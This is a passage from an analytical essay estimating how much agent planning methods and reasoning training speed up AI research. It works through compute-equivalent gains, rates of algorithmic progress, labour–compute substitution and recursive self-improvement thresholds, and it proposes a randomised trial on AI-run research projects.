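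These figures describe the models of 2023, and they can be high simply because extra training compute does little to raise the test score. Suppose a method adds 10 points to a score. If doubling the training compute adds 5 points, the method is worth two doublings, a gain of 4. If doubling adds only 1 point, the method is worth ten doublings, a gain of 1,024, although it still adds the same 10 points. Davidson and colleagues got a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a maths benchmark, and considered some of their estimates implausibly high. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does best. Some tasks that agents do, such as running code, are impossible for a bare language model however much it is trained, so the measure is meaningless for those tasks.

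Comparing such gains with general progress shows how narrow they can be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from ten times as much training compute at about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the much later Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points. If the tenfold gain from LATS had applied to everything a model does, tree search alone would have been worth nearly as much as all the progress between those two models.

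Training models to reason produced a broader gain. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about 9 on difficult science questions. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. In the Anthropic models, roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

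Gains from separate methods also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a series of pretraining improvements one at a time and multiplied the results, which predicted a combined gain of 21.7x. When they put all the improvements into one model, the gain was 7.9x. They didn't test scaffolds, but planning methods probably overlap too. A search procedure that doubles a bare model's performance may add little to a model that has already learned to check its work and backtrack.

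The calculated speedup also depends on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A planning paper that compares its method with an outdated agent can likewise report a large gain that frontier developers already have.

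Even a reliable figure has to be compared with how fast methods are improving overall, and estimates of that vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and suggests that much of the improvement comes from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for developers matching a level of capability that others have already reached.

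| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What a 10% gain in efficiency is worth |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 74 days of progress |
| 3-fold | 32 days |
| 10-fold | 15 days |
| 60-fold | 9 days |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower rows of the table, which give broader and faster rates, better suit a planning method that improves agents after training.

### Why a better score may not speed up research

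A 10% gain that is worth 15 days of progress doesn't bring very capable AI forward by 15 days, because compute-equivalent gain measures how good an agent is, not how fast the whole field moves (*g*). If a developer adopts a method in January instead of July, its agents are better for six months, and after July they are as good as they would have been anyway. AI that would have arrived in 2029 still arrives on the same date, unless the better agents did something lasting in those six months, such as speeding up research or attracting investment.

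How much a planning method speeds up AI research depends on what it makes agents better at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. The LATS paper tests its method on online shopping as well as programming. An agent that shops better does little for AI research, but a method that helps agents plan experiments could do much more.

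The amount of computing the method uses also matters. A company may be willing to pay for 80 times as much computing to solve one difficult problem. But if its research agents used that much on every task, they would take chips away from the experiments they are supposed to plan.

### Researchers or compute as the bottleneck

A company's spending shares give a simple estimate of how much small changes in research labour (from people or AI systems) or compute affect its research effort. A company that spends its budget well gets about the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. An extra 1% of an input then raises research effort by about 1% times that input's share of spending. If salaries are a third of costs, 1% more labour raises research effort by about a third of a percent.

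This rule makes it possible to convert a compute-equivalent gain into a rough value for *g*. Suppose a planning method improves everything a model does by as much as 10% more training compute would, which is worth about 0.6 points on the Epoch index. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate from this that each point raised productivity by about 9%. The method would then make researchers about 5.5% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models, so research effort would rise by about 1.8%, close to the 2% in the middle case.

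That figure is probably too high for most planning methods. Few of them improve everything a model does, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The result also covers only progress from better methods, not from buying more chips. But the calculation may now underestimate how much better planning raises *g*, because that effect should grow as agents do more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

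The effect of larger changes depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Extra labour keeps helping if researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, but if every idea needs a large test run, the shortage soon limits progress. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, and if it is near 0, a company needs both in fixed proportions.

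Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A model based on the amount of compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute are good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, which made each experiment near the frontier more expensive. A model based on the number of such experiments gives an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can hardly replace experiments at all.

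The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, which would mean that experiments used far more than those runs did. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over the decade could badly distort the second model. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and called it inconclusive.

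This disagreement makes little difference for a single planning method. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at the start. If a method makes labour 2% more productive, research effort rises by about 1% with an elasticity of 2.58, and by nearly as much with an elasticity of 0.1. The elasticity matters more as improvements accumulate. If labour becomes ten times as productive and compute stays the same, research effort rises 4.6-fold with the higher elasticity. With the lower one it rises by only 8%, and a further method that saves labour adds almost nothing.

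The researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 expected something between these extremes. They imagined a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, limited mainly by compute for experiments. On average, each doubling of labour would then speed up progress by 7% to 36%. One of them thought abundant labour would be especially useful for finding better prompts and scaffolds, which need little compute to test.

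Planning methods can also ease a shortage of compute if they help agents learn more from each experiment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. At that rate, a method that had the same effect as 4% more compute would raise research speed by about 2%. The example illustrates a modelling assumption rather than a measurement, but it shows that a method can speed up research even where extra labour would not.

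Repayment also depends on how much AI progress speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for recent years is 9%, though they think it is rising. Below the threshold, a head start in methods gradually shrinks, because the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the speedup from better AI. Above it, the head start would grow, and repayment would be negative.

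A developer could avoid much of this guesswork with a randomised trial, giving the planning method to the agents on some research projects and not on others. If the results of similar projects typically vary by 50%, the trial would need about 10,000 projects in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as 2%. That is impossible with human researchers, but AI systems now run short research projects by themselves. At the average of $282 a run that Jaffe and Sherburn reported for Claude Opus 5.5, 20,000 projects would cost about $5.6 million. A frontier developer could afford that, though most university groups couldn't.
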